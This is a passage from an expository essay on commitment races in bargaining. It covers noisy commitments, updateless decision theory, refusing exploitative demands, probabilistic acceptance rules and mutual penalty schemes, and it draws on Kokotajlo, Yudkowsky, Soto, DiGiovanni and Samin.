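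Suppose the follower misreads the leader's action 1% of the time. If the follower is certain the leader has chosen S, it will choose S even if it appears to see C, because it will assume it has misread the action. But then the leader can switch to C and get 6, so the follower can't be certain of S. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for both to choose C, just as if the leader could not commit first.

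When the two sides are dividing a pie, similar noise again makes every pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole pie an equilibrium. Suppose B is certain that A has demanded 50. If B then observes a demand of 90, it assumes the observation is wrong and still demands 50. Any demand above 50 would therefore earn A nothing, so A demands 50. The same reasoning supports demands of 90 and 10. A's commitment might still win it a large share, but A can no longer count on this. In the game studied by Fischer and colleagues, by contrast, B knows when it has seen the true demand, so it has no reason to ignore it.

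The argument depends on the follower being certain of what the leader will do. Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that there is always another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the leader keeps almost all of its advantage if the noise is small. In Bagwell's example with 1% noise, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A follower that appears to see C cannot tell whether the leader chose C or the follower misread S, and it chooses S about half the time. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower reads the leader's action correctly at least three quarters of the time.

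Experiments support this more optimistic view. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play a similar game for five rounds. When readings were wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders committed to S in the first round and 19 in the last. When readings were wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. The followers mostly responded to the action they saw, so the leaders learned that committing was worthwhile.

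A follower may also fail to observe the leader's action because observing it has a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small observation cost leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the action were unobservable. A follower that is sure what it would see won't pay to look, so the leader can't influence it by changing the action. But this result also assumes very exact reasoning, and commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational.

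In some games, seeing a claim imperfectly leads to open conflict. Wolitzky considers a game in which one agent claims a share, possibly more than the whole pie, and a responder sees the claim imperfectly and can only accept or reject it. If the responder accepted everything, the claimant would ask for more than the whole pie, so the responder has to reject claims that look too large. In any equilibrium in which the responder ever accepts, the claimant asks for exactly the whole pie, and the responder rejects often enough to deter a larger claim. If the responder observes the claim with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 units on a pie of 100, Wolitzky's equilibrium condition implies that it rejects at least 4.5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 unit, this minimum falls to about 0.3%. The agents fight even though they know each other's preferences perfectly,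 because the claimant can't prove that it has asked for slightly less than the whole pie.

### The option to wait

An agent that wants to avoid incompatible commitments could wait. Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme study this option in *On the Nash bargaining solution with noise* (2004), where the size of the pie is uncertain. Each agent can commit to a demand before learning the size or wait until both can see it. The option to wait makes the predicted division much less equal.

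To see why, suppose the pie is equally likely to have any size from 100 to 110 units. An agent that waits gets whatever a committed agent leaves, and two agents that wait split the pie equally. If B has committed to 50, A is sure to get 50 by committing to 50 too, but it does better by waiting, which gets it between 50 and 60 units. So two commitments to 50 are not an equilibrium. If B waits, however, A's best choice is to commit to 100, which is sure to fit and leaves B only 5 units on average. B cannot do better by committing too, because its best demand, 5 units, would fit only half the time.

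Güth and colleagues find that when the uncertainty is small, the game has two strict equilibria, each giving one agent almost everything. As in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the agents still have to settle which of them will give way. If a commitment determines only who makes the first offer, the division is again close to the Nash bargaining solution, so letting agents race to make the first offer is less dangerous than letting them race to commit to a share.

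Greater uncertainty about the size of the pie gives agents a better reason to wait. *Preemption or Wait and See?* examines a related choice and finds that committing early is dominant if the uncertainty is small enough. Otherwise, whether to commit early depends on how the possible sizes are distributed and on the agents' attitude to risk. For example, if the pie is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 200 units, the best commitment against an agent that waits is 100, which succeeds half the time and earns 50 on average. If both wait and split the pie evenly, each also gets 50 on average, but with less risk. A risk-averse agent would therefore rather wait if it expected the other to wait.

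### Locked in before verification

Even an agent that is willing to yield may learn of the other's commitment too late. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may therefore lock in 60% before either finds out about the other's commitment.

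Suppose each AI is equally likely to lock in a demand for 60% of the resource at any moment over ten days, and that verifying the other's demand takes a day. An AI that verifies the other's demand before making its own commitment settles for 40%. There is a 19% chance that they commit within a day of each other and both demand 60%. If they get nothing when this happens, each expects about 40.5% of the resource. An AI that commits at the very start does better, because the demands clash only if the other also commits on the first day. It gets 60% nine times out of ten, or 54% on average. But if both AIs commit at the start for this reason, their demands are certain to clash.

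Faster verification reduces the risk only if the AIs don't respond by committing sooner. An AI could also promise to withdraw its demand if it later found that the other had made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this may not help, since the other AI could exploit the promise by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it can't withdraw, even though both would be safer if neither made one.

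### Whether there is any hurry

The agents in Kokotajlo's argument commit too early because they are afraid of learning the other's commitment first. One can object that, at least in acausal bargaining, they have no reason to hurry. An agent there learns of the other's commitment by simulating the other in detail, and it can put this off until it has thought about bargaining in general for as long as it likes, chosen its demand, and bound itself to it. It would face a deadline if its decision eventually took so much computation that others could no longer simulate it and learn of its commitment, but that deadline is probably a long way off.

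On this view, the simple, stubborn agents that win in thought experiments are not much of a threat. An agent as simple as a rock has nothing to offer in a trade. If a more intelligent agent has deliberately created a stubborn one, the others are in effect bargaining with its creator, and they can refuse to look at the stubborn agent until they have made their own commitments.

The objection weakens the claim that agents must commit with almost no thought, but it assumes that an agent can work out a sensible demand without predicting the other's demand. This may be difficult, since a sensible demand depends on what others are likely to demand. An agent that thinks hard about what a typical opponent would do may accidentally predict what its actual opponent will do, and it can't then unlearn this.

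Agents that commit without knowing how others might respond pose a harder problem. Suppose A has committed to taking 50 of 100 units and refusing anyone who demands more than 50. A then considers making an exception for any agent that committed to demanding 80 before it could have known A might make one. The exception would get A 20 units from such an agent instead of nothing. It seems harmless, because the agent can't have demanded 80 in the hope of benefiting from it.

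But if thoughtful agents generally make this exception, they reward agents that commit in ignorance. An agent that has never considered the matter gets 80 units, while one that has thought it through gets 50, or 20 when it meets an ignorant agent. No agent can deliberately exploit the exception, but one that commits before thinking about it may still benefit from it. Agents would also have a reason to disguise deliberate commitments as innocent ones. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit before thinking again, unless thoughtful agents are willing to refuse even those who could not have foreseen the refusal.

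## Refusing demands one already knows about

A rational agent may not have to yield to a commitment it has seen. Kokotajlo's argument, however, assumes that an agent that learns of a demand for 80 units will accept the remaining 20. This assumption seems hard to object to, since 20 units are better than none.

### Choosing a policy before the demand arrives

An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best before it made its observations. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains this with a game called Counterfactual Mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads.

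Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and a policy of not paying is worth nothing. Most agents would therefore like to bind themselves, before the toss, to paying. If they haven't done so, they keep their $100 when they see heads, whereas an updateless agent still pays.

In the pie example, seeing a demand for 80 is like seeing the coin land heads. Before B knows which opponent it will face, it can compare policies, which are rules for responding to every demand it might see. One policy is to accept whatever is left. Another is to refuse any share below 50, which leaves both sides with nothing if the opponent demands more than 50. Under the second policy, B loses 20 units whenever it meets an opponent committed to 80, but the policy can still be better if enough opponents foresee the refusal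 and demand 50 instead. An updateless B compares the policies using its original beliefs, and if refusing is better by those beliefs, it refuses even after seeing this opponent demand 80.

Is it rational to refuse at that point? The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide their dispositions from the other. One always carries out his threats and has a bomb that could blow up the island, so he can force the other to work for him. The victim can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, because the other man will see the change and have no reason to threaten him again. Parfit thought it would be rational to make this change. But he thought that if the man with the bomb forgot that the victim had changed, and threatened to kill them both unless he got a coconut, it would be irrational for the victim to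 ignore that threat.

An updateless agent disagrees with Parfit about the coconut. On both views, an agent may do well to bind itself to refusing if it can do so in time and show that it has. They differ on whether an agent that hasn't bound itself should refuse when it faces a demand for 80.

A's demand may not be final even when B already knows about it. If A decides what to demand by simulating B's reaction to a demand for 80, the simulated B sees the same demand a real B would see, and its refusal gives A a reason to ask for less. B may be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated, so it can't be sure that refusing comes too late to help.

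### How many opponents must adapt

Suppose a fraction m of B's opponents predict B's policy and make the demand that is best for them. The rest demand 80 regardless of what B does.

If B always yields, the opponents who predict this demand nearly everything, and B gets 20 from each of the others. It therefore earns about 20(1 − m) on average. If B refuses anything below 50, the opponents who predict this demand 50, and B gets nothing from the others, so it earns 50m. Refusing is better when

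50m > 20(1 − m), or m > 2/7.

| Opponents who adapt | B always yields | B refuses anything below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 5 |
| 2/7, about 29% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 |
| 80% | 4 | 40 |

B can therefore do well by refusing even if most of its opponents will never adapt. The share that must adapt depends on how much the stubborn opponents leave B. If they demand 95, B gives up only 5 units by refusing, so refusing is worthwhile if 9% of opponents adapt. If they demand 60, B gives up 40, and the threshold rises to 44%. So B has a stronger reason to refuse outrageous demands than slightly unfair ones. The threshold also depends on how much the adaptable opponents would take from an agent that yields. If they would stop at 80, yielding earns 20 from everyone, and refusing is better only if more than 40% of opponents adapt.

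An opponent counts toward m only if it would have made a different demand had B's policy been different. It is easy to overestimate m by also counting opponents that correctly expect B to refuse but are already committed to demanding 80.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, distinguishes what the other player expects if you are going to do something from what he would expect if you were to do it. Suppose a driver in Chicken believes that she will do whatever is rational and that the other driver can work out what that is. She can then reasonably think, "If I'm going to drive straight on, he expects me to." But it doesn't follow that if she *were* to drive straight on, he would expect it and swerve. If swerving is rational, he expects her to swerve, and he will be wrong if she doesn't.

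Gibbard compares this to a man who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so whichever total he marks will be the right one. It would still be silly to mark $130 because he would rather have $130 than $125. Drivers who go straight in order to be expected to go straight make the same mistake, and if both do it, they crash.

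B would be making this mistake if it refused low offers only because agents that refuse tend to meet modest demands. The demands have to be modest because B would refuse low offers. This is plausible if opponents can read B's program before they commit. Some decision theorists think it can also be true without such contact, when two agents reason in the same way and neither could have reached a different conclusion unless the other had too. Gibbard's drivers have no such link, so the case for refusing is much weaker for agents like them.

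B's opponents also have to believe that it will refuse. Suppose half of them would adapt to a policy of refusal, but only half of those can tell that B has such a policy, and everyone else demands 80. Then m is 25%, and B earns 12.5 units by refusing but 15 by yielding.

### Whether sound agents would race at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who devised an approach called timeless decision theory, thinks that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems to be committed. A sound agent would refuse unfair demands often enough that nobody gained by making them, and an opponent couldn't get around this by committing earlier. (He would refuse with a certain probability instead of every time.)

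He developed his theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew everything about each other would have to betray each other in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races. In some versions of the race, the agent with less computing power wins because it commits before it can work out what the other will do, and he takes this as a sign of a mistake in the reasoning. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain in a way that gives neither a reason to try to be one step more sophisticated than the other.

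This argument is better than it might seem, because it doesn't require opponents to be kind or even to know exactly whom they are facing. Suppose A must choose its demand without knowing whether B yields or refuses anything below 50. Demanding 50 earns 50 in either case. Demanding 80 earns 80 if B yields and nothing if B refuses, so it is better than demanding 50 only if the chance that B yields is above 5/8. If A knows that more than three eighths of the agents it might meet refuse, it does better to demand 50. Kokotajlo agrees that the incentive to make exploitative commitments reverses once enough other agents have defences against them. Bullies would then waste resources on fights, and others might gang up on them in advance.

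But the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor guide to dividing a pie. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that both players in that dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. They just need a way to make each player's cooperation depend on the other's. Two agents dividing a pie also want to avoid getting nothing, but one may insist on an 80/20 split while the other insists on 50/50. Greater intelligence can help them reach an outcome they both favour, but it is much less clear that it would make them favour the same split.

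Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, was less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 and had got stuck, as had others. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai could not see how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it just as plausible that the "solution" would be everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

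Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and had no way to derive one from first principles. His view is therefore best understood as a claim about what sound agents would be like. It is a reason to distrust any theory under which agents should race, but an agent can't use it to work out what to demand from an opponent with a different idea of what sound agents do.

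Kokotajlo's position is between the two. His original argument concerned agents that choose only by expected consequences, and he agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well. But he suspects that no simple rule of the kind decision theorists study would do so among many different agents that can learn about one another and modify themselves, and that many ordinary people might do better than the best such rule.

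He therefore suggests considering less tidy methods. An agent could have a constraint against being exploited, which would require it to recognise exploitation. If its test were too narrow, a clever opponent could find an unfair demand that passed, while too broad a test would make the agent turn down good deals. The agent could also keep learning about the world but avoid thinking about what hostile agents are likely to demand until it had found a good way to bargain. And it could learn from the many cases in history where people with different ideas of fairness had to get along.

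Dai points out that people are not very good at refusing such demands. Many give in to empty threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learned how to bargain from people, or deferred to them, might be no better. Kokotajlo replies that society mostly functions despite this. For example, most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. This is somewhat reassuring for agents under a common authority, but it doesn't help two agents with nobody above them to punish an excessive demand.

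### The rock with an ultimatum

The hardest case for a policy of refusal is an opponent that has made itself unable to respond. Suppose A turns itself into the equivalent of a rock with "80 or nothing" written on it. The rock can't predict what B will do or lower its demand, so if B refuses, B loses 20 units without influencing A. B therefore seems to have reason to make an exception for rocks, but doing so would give A a good reason to become one and restart the race to commit first.

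One reply is that B's refusal is aimed at A's decision to become a rock. When A made that decision, it could still think about B's policy, and it would not have gone ahead if it had expected B to refuse. B is therefore bargaining with the agent A was before it became a rock.

A could try to hide where the rock came from, so that B would think nobody had made it to exploit anyone. But if most of the rocks B meets were disguised this way, B has reason to suspect them all. Let g be the fraction of rocks whose makers would have demanded 50 instead if they had expected B to refuse rocks. Yielding to every rock earns B 20 units. Refusing them all earns B an average of 50g, because the deterred makers become ordinary opponents who ask for half. So B should refuse if g is above 40%. If only one rock in ten has such a maker, B should take the 20, even though this lets the occasional exploiter succeed.

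B would do better still if it could yield only to opponents that could never have been deterred. In the earlier case, half of B's opponents adapt to its policy and half always demand 80. If B could tell them apart, it would earn 35 units on average, compared with 25 if it refused every low offer. However, adaptable opponents that could pass for stubborn ones would get 80 instead of 50. If more than two thirds of the adaptable opponents managed this, B would average less than 25 and would do better to refuse every low offer.

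*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) points out that the winners in thought experiments about commitment races are often as simple as rocks. A rock with something to bargain over probably has a more capable maker, which is a reason to refuse its demand. But refusing can deter the maker only if the maker's decision depended on what it expected B to do.

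It is doubtful that an agent much simpler than B, and unable to simulate it, can predict that B will refuse its demand. It may still be able to, since B's policy could rest on a simple principle, such as never rewarding a demand made to exploit agents that yield. A simple agent could think of that principle even if it could predict nothing else about B. But an agent that committed to its demand before considering the possibility of refusal would not have been deterred by any principle.

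DiGiovanni quotes Udell, who argues that a bot could beat a committed refuser only "by accident", by binding itself before it understood why this was valuable. That may be true of a bot that faces one known refuser. But a maker that faces a varied population could understand the matter fully, know that some agents refuse rocks, and still decide that the risk was worth taking because it expected most agents to yield. If it then met B, B's refusal would leave them both with nothing, although the maker had neither acted by accident nor reasoned badly from its own beliefs. Only a different belief about its opponents in general would have deterred it.

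### When the priors don't match

An agent's prior is what it believes before it considers its observations. Soto argues that updatelessness doesn't remove the commitment race because the agents still have to act on their priors, which may lead them to incompatible policies.

Suppose A and B are both updateless, and each must choose a demand it will stick to whatever it later learns about the other. Each thinks the other will either yield or insist on 50. As before, demanding 50 is safe, and demanding 80 is better if the chance that the other yields is above 62.5%.

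Under A's prior, that chance is 70%, so A expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 units from demanding 80 and does so. Under B's prior, it is 50%, so B would expect only 40 units from demanding 80 and demands 50 instead. Their demands add up to 130, so both get nothing. If A had put the chance at 60%, it would also have demanded 50, and they would have divided the pie evenly.

Neither agent has miscalculated. Each may learn exactly what the other has demanded before the bargaining ends, but its policy was designed not to respond to such information. DiGiovanni describes two updateless agents as being back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each dares to the extent that it expects the other to swerve. Having the same prior isn't enough to prevent conflict. If both thought there was a 70% chance that the other would yield, both would demand 80. To avoid this, they would need to realise that they were reasoning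 in the same way and would therefore make the same demand.

Soto argues that A faces a trade-off in learning more about B before choosing its policy. Better information would help A avoid a clash, but if A's demand depends on what it learns about B, B can influence that demand by being stubborn. A cannot avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

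DiGiovanni agrees that a more open-minded kind of updatelessness could prevent some of the foolish commitments in Kokotajlo's argument. An agent of this kind does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to. If it clashes with another agent only because it had never thought of the other's standard of fairness, it can correct that oversight. But it may have considered that standard and still prefer a larger demand because it expects the other agent to give in, and thinking more carefully about fairness won't necessarily change that preference.

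DiGiovanni also asks under what conditions a policy of demanding a fair share and refusing unfair demands would solve the problem. One possibility is that almost all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it. If they must commit before they can communicate, each would have to reason in much the same way as the others and see its own choice as determining theirs. He doubts this, since agents may have to bargain before they are especially good at it. Even two agents with the same decision theory may describe the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. What works in bargaining also depends on one's opponents, so agents with different histories may learn different lessons.

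A might instead choose its policy as a best reply to B's. But B has refused to reply to A's policy in this way because it doesn't want A to exploit it, and A may refuse for the same reason. B hopes that A will lower its demand when it sees that B has committed to 50, and A hopes that B will accept 20 when it sees that A has committed to 80. This reasoning doesn't show which of them should give way.

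B's refusals are meant to give A a reason to adopt B's idea of a fair share. Soto adds that A could punish B according to how far B's idea of a fair share is from its own, which would give B a reason to adopt A's. Yudkowsky would object that sound agents avoid this kind of contest in sophistication. Soto accepts that they could avoid it, but sees no good reason to think that most of them would. An agent will want to be stubborn if it expects others to simulate it and adapt, and he doesn't think that expectation is particularly unlikely.

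Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires capable agents to expect one another to refuse exploitative demands, and to have compatible ideas about which demands are exploitative. DiGiovanni and Soto can show that races remain possible from a much weaker assumption, namely that some capable agents expect most of their opponents to yield and would rather act on this belief than wait to find out whether it is true.

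Even so, DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because a fair demand is acceptable to a wider range of opponents than an unfair one. Soto is more pessimistic, and thinks superintelligent AI systems probably wouldn't easily coordinate without falling into commitment races. He is also unsure which agents would do best in the long run, because an agent can lose heavily in conflicts if it stakes everything on its priors, but one that always adapts may lose most of its resources to agents that exploit it.

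Refusal is most wasteful when two agents almost agree. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and A demands 52 because it sincerely believes that is its fair share. If B refuses anything below 50, it turns down 48 units because they are 2 fewer than it considers fair, and both agents get nothing.

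## Making the loss grow with the overlap

B could avoid losing 48 units by accepting demands that are only slightly unfair. But if it always accepted 48, anyone who knew this would demand 52. B needs a way of responding that sometimes lets it accept less than a fair share, yet gives the other agent no reason to demand more than a fair share.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggested that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. In his example, the fair bargain gives two agents 12 each, and they get 8 each without a bargain. The second agent sincerely thinks a fair bargain would give it 13 and the first agent 11. If the first agent agreed to that, it would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can safely agree to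 a bargain that gives it 10 and the second agent 11. Both do better than 8, and the second agent still gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting the first agent's idea of fairness.

### Accepting with a probability

To apply this principle to a pie, the agents need outcomes in which both get less than a fair share. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky creates these outcomes by leaving the response partly to chance. Suppose B thinks 50 is fair and A demands 60. B accepts the remaining 40 with a probability just under 5/6, and otherwise both get nothing. A then gets just under 5/6 × 60 = 50 units on average, so it would have done slightly better by asking for 50. B gets about 5/6 × 40 = 33.3 units on average, but would get nothing if it always refused.

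For any demand x above 50, B can keep A's average just under 50 by accepting with probability just under 50/x. The table compares this probability with how often people accepted such offers in $10 experiments, using figures from *Ultimatum Game*.

| A demands | B accepts with probability just under | B's average | Average loss to the two together | People who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 96% | 46.2 | 3.8 | no figure |
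| 60 | 83% | 33.3 | 16.7 | 79% |
| 70 | 71% | 21.4 | 28.6 | 45% |
| 80 | 62.5% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 27% |
| 90 | 56% | 5.6 | 44.4 | 20% |

A small disagreement about fairness now causes a small loss. B has no reason to refuse more often than this, since extra refusals would hurt both agents and aren't needed to deter A. *Probabilistic Negotiation* also points out that an unfair offer "could be an honest mistake".

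The rule also makes resistance worthwhile when a larger share of opponents is stubborn. When the opponents who didn't adapt always demanded 80, refusing every low offer beat yielding only if more than 2/7 (about 29%) of opponents adapted. With probabilistic acceptance, B gets an average of 12.5 units from each stubborn opponent, so the threshold falls to 13%.

However, the rule deters A by only a tiny margin, which disappears if A might be facing someone who accepts more often. Suppose most agents accept a 30-unit offer 70% of the time, which gives A an average of 49 units for demanding 70. *Ultimatum Game* points out that if more than one agent in 14 accepts such offers 90% of the time, A does better to demand 70 from everyone. To deter A, the cautious majority must then refuse more often. If 10% of agents always accept a demand for 80, the rest have to lower their acceptance rate from 62.5%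 to 58%. If 30% always accept, the rest have to lower it to 46%. Once five eighths always accept, the rest can't deter A even by always refusing.

This might explain why people are so much harsher than the rule. With the acceptance rates in the table, someone who demanded $7 out of $10 got only $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 for someone who offered an even split.

B must also bind itself to the outcome of the draw. If the outcome is to refuse, B can still get 40 units by accepting anyway, and if A expects B to do that, A will demand 60. So the rule is also a commitment, and it deters A only if A knows about it before choosing a demand.

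### Giving in to threats

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) applies the same method to threats and commitments in general. It argues that an agent can give in most of the time, as long as it refuses often enough that others gain nothing by threatening it.

In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5, so tossing a fair coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2. If one driver commits to going straight and the other is an agent that swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would give. The agent averages about −4, which is poor but far better than the −100 it would get by never swerving.

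The calculation leaves little room for error. If the agent swerved 98% of the time, the other driver would get 2.9 on average and would have been right to make the threat. An agent therefore needs to know the other side's payoffs quite accurately. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about them not to give in at all.

Readers of his post found this hard to reconcile with ordinary prudence. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, even though a boulder has no known payoffs. Samin agreed, provided that nobody had set the boulder rolling to influence the driver. That condition brings back the problem of rocks whose makers hide the rocks' origin.

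Another objection is that A can exploit B's random acceptance by making more than one offer. Suppose A first demands 90, which B accepts with probability 5/9, and then offers an even split if B refuses, which B accepts. A gets about 72 on average, so it gains a lot by opening with an outrageous demand. Samin suggests that B reject all the early offers, bargain until A reaches its last one, and randomize only on that one. This works if B can tell which offer is the last. But A may have a good reason to return later with a better offer, for instance because its alternative to a deal turned out worse than it had expected. If B refuses to reopen the talks, it loses deals that would benefit both sides. If B is willing to reopen them, A can pretend to have learned something new.

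One reader proposed a simpler rule, under which B accepts with a probability equal to the share it is offered. A still does best to offer half, but B rejects even that fair offer half the time. B accepts an offer of 40% only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under Yudkowsky's rule. Many response rules discourage unfair demands, but they differ greatly in how much value is lost to rejected offers.

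### Cutting the other side's share

Probabilistic acceptance relies on one agent responding after seeing the other's demand. When both agents make sealed, binding demands, neither can respond afterward, so they need to build any milder response to an overlap into their commitments.

Suppose each agent commits to a demand and to a way of punishing the other for demanding too much. If the demands overlap, each agent first destroys enough of the other's share to leave the other with only what the agent's own demand didn't claim. It then destroys another r units of the other's share for each unit by which its own share falls short of its demand.

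If both agents demand 51 and r = 1/2, each first cuts the other to 49. Both are now 2 units short of their demands, so each destroys 1 more unit of the other's share, which leaves 48. That makes them 3 units short, so the additional penalty rises from 1 unit to 1.5 and leaves 47.5. The cuts keep shrinking, and both shares settle at 47. The agents can skip the steps and go straight to 47.

The original proposal covered only this pair of demands, but the same reasoning yields a general formula. Let the demands be a and b, so that they overlap by v = a + b − 100. Let A's final share fall short of its demand by s, and B's by t. A loses the overlap, plus r units for each unit of B's shortfall, and the same is true of B:

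s = v + rt and t = v + rs.

These equations imply that s and t are equal and that each is v/(1 − r). A's final share is therefore

a − v/(1 − r) = (100 − b − ra)/(1 − r),

and B's is the same with a and b exchanged. If the formula gives either agent a negative share, the agent with the smaller demand gets nothing, and its shortfall can grow no further. If that agent is B, A keeps 100 − b − rb, or nothing if that is negative.

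With r = 1/2, each agent gets its demand minus twice the overlap. Together they lose three units of pie for every unit of overlap, until one of them has nothing left. Two demands of 60 leave each agent 20 units, and two demands of 66⅔ leave both with nothing. Demands of 90 and 50 leave the first agent 10 units and the second nothing.

### How harsh the penalty should be

Without the second round of cuts, neither agent would have a reason to demand less than the whole pie. If r is 0, A gets 100 − b whenever the demands overlap, however much it has demanded. If B has demanded 51, A gets 49 whether it demands 49, 70 or 100. If B has demanded only 30, A gets 70 by demanding 70, but only 49 by demanding 49. Demanding the whole pie therefore weakly dominates every smaller demand, but if both agents do so, neither gets anything.

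Readers of Yudkowsky's 2013 post discussed a proposal with the same effect, in which each agent receives what the *other* considers its fair share. This wastes as little as possible when two agents sincerely disagree. For example, if they demand 52 and 50, they get 50 and 48. One commenter objected that an agent that asks for too much reduces the other's share but not its own. Yudkowsky added that if even a few agents could be exploited, everyone would have a reason to adopt a greedier idea of fairness, and greedy agents would then waste a lot when they met.

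Even a small penalty removes this indifference. *Cooperative Oracles* gave an early example in 2017, with two players who each think they should get 1.1 and the other should get 0.8. For each unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists on reducing the other's 0.8 by 0.1. Both end up with about 0.77, only about 0.03 less than they would get without the penalty.

With any r above 0 and below 1, the exact fits are equilibria, as in Nash's demand game. If B demands less than the whole pie, A gets the most by demanding exactly what B has left, because asking for less wastes part of the pie and asking for more incurs a penalty. The fragile pair in which both demand everything is also still an equilibrium. The penalty reduces the loss from guessing wrong, but it doesn't help the agents choose among the exact fits.

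An agent that has to guess can work out its best demand from r. If it asks for one more unit, it gains 1 unit when the demands fit and loses r/(1 − r) when they overlap. These balance when the chance of a fit is r, so the agent should choose the demand that has a probability r of fitting. (This assumes that no overlap it considers possible would leave either agent with nothing.)

Suppose again that the agent thinks the other's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60. Under Nash's rule, it should ask for 40. With r = 1/2, it should ask for 50, which has an even chance of fitting and earns 45 units on average. Two agents with this belief would both ask for 50 and divide the pie exactly. With r = 1/4, they would each ask for 55 and get 41.7. With r = 3/4, they would each ask for 45 and leave 10 units unclaimed, unless they had backup commitments to divide the remainder. So a penalty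 of one half suits agents that expect each other's demands to be spread evenly around half the pie.

The penalty works less well when the agents know very little about each other. If r = 1/2 and the other agent's demand could be anything from 0 to 100, an agent that asks for 50 earns 31.3 units on average. It earns 33.3 by asking for 66⅔ or any larger amount. Large overlaps will leave one or both agents with nothing anyway, so there is less to lose by asking for more. But two agents that reason this way both get nothing.

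A softer penalty can also lead to more overlaps. In the version of Chicken with demands of 40 and 60, agents who both demand 60 now get 20 units each instead of nothing. If the agents randomise, this makes demanding 60 more attractive, and each does so half the time, up from a third. The demands overlap in 25% of encounters instead of 11%, and the average loss is still 20 units.

The greedier agent also loses less than the other. If A demands 70 and B demands 50, with r = 1/2, each gets 40 units less than it demanded, so A gets 30 and B gets 10. Compared with an even split, A loses 20 units and B loses 40, even though only A asked for more than half. A would still have done better to demand 50.

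This also means A can still profit from committing first. If B sees A's demand for 70 before committing, B gets 30 units by asking for 30 but only 10 by asking for 50. The penalty can keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but it does not stop an uncommitted agent from giving way to a demand it has seen.

### Giving the greedier agent a second chance

An outside authority can treat an overlap more gently, because it can make rules for both agents and doesn't have to rely on them to punish each other. In one modified demand game, the agent that demanded more may revise its demand. If the demands are equal, a coin toss decides which agent may revise. An agent that originally demanded x can go down as far as 100 − x, the amount it would have left for the other agent. If it does, the new division takes effect for certain. If it insists on x, both get nothing. Between these two points,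 the probability that the revised division takes effect falls linearly as the revised demand rises.

An agent that revises its demand to z therefore gets it with probability (x − z)/(2x − 100). If x is no more than 66⅔, it does best to lower its demand to 100 − x. If x is larger, it does best to lower its demand to x/2 and accept some risk. After demands of 70 and 50, the agent that demanded 70 lowers its demand to 35, which succeeds with probability 7/8. It gets 30.6 units on average, and the other agent gets 56.9.

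Unlike the mutual penalties, this rule removes the unequal exact fits. If two agents are about to take 60 and 40, the second can demand 55 instead. The first still demands more, so it lowers its demand from 60 to 40 and the second gets 60. A similar move works against every unequal division. An agent that raises its demand from an even split becomes the reviser and gets less than 50 on average.

On a simple pie, only one other equilibrium remains, in which both agents demand everything. The agent that the coin toss selects then asks for half and succeeds half the time, so each agent gets 25 units on average. This equilibrium is worse for both than the even split, and it no longer exists if the agents value the pie so that equal utilities give each of them slightly more than half of its maximum utility.

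The rule suits agents that misjudge each other slightly. An agent that expects the other to demand anything from 40 to 60 does best by demanding about 51.4. If both agents do this, their demands overlap by 2.9 units, one of them lowers its demand to 48.6, and they lose nothing. But the rule does not extend easily to larger groups. A single agent can secure 25 units on average by demanding the whole pie and then revising that to half. An agent that would otherwise get 20 units in an equal division among five gains from this, so the natural extensions of the rule support equal division among at most four.

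The authority also has to decide which agent is greedier. This is simple if both value every unit equally. Otherwise, the authority needs a common scale for measuring their gains, and the agents may disagree about that scale for the same reasons they disagree about fairness.

### Carrying out one demand at random

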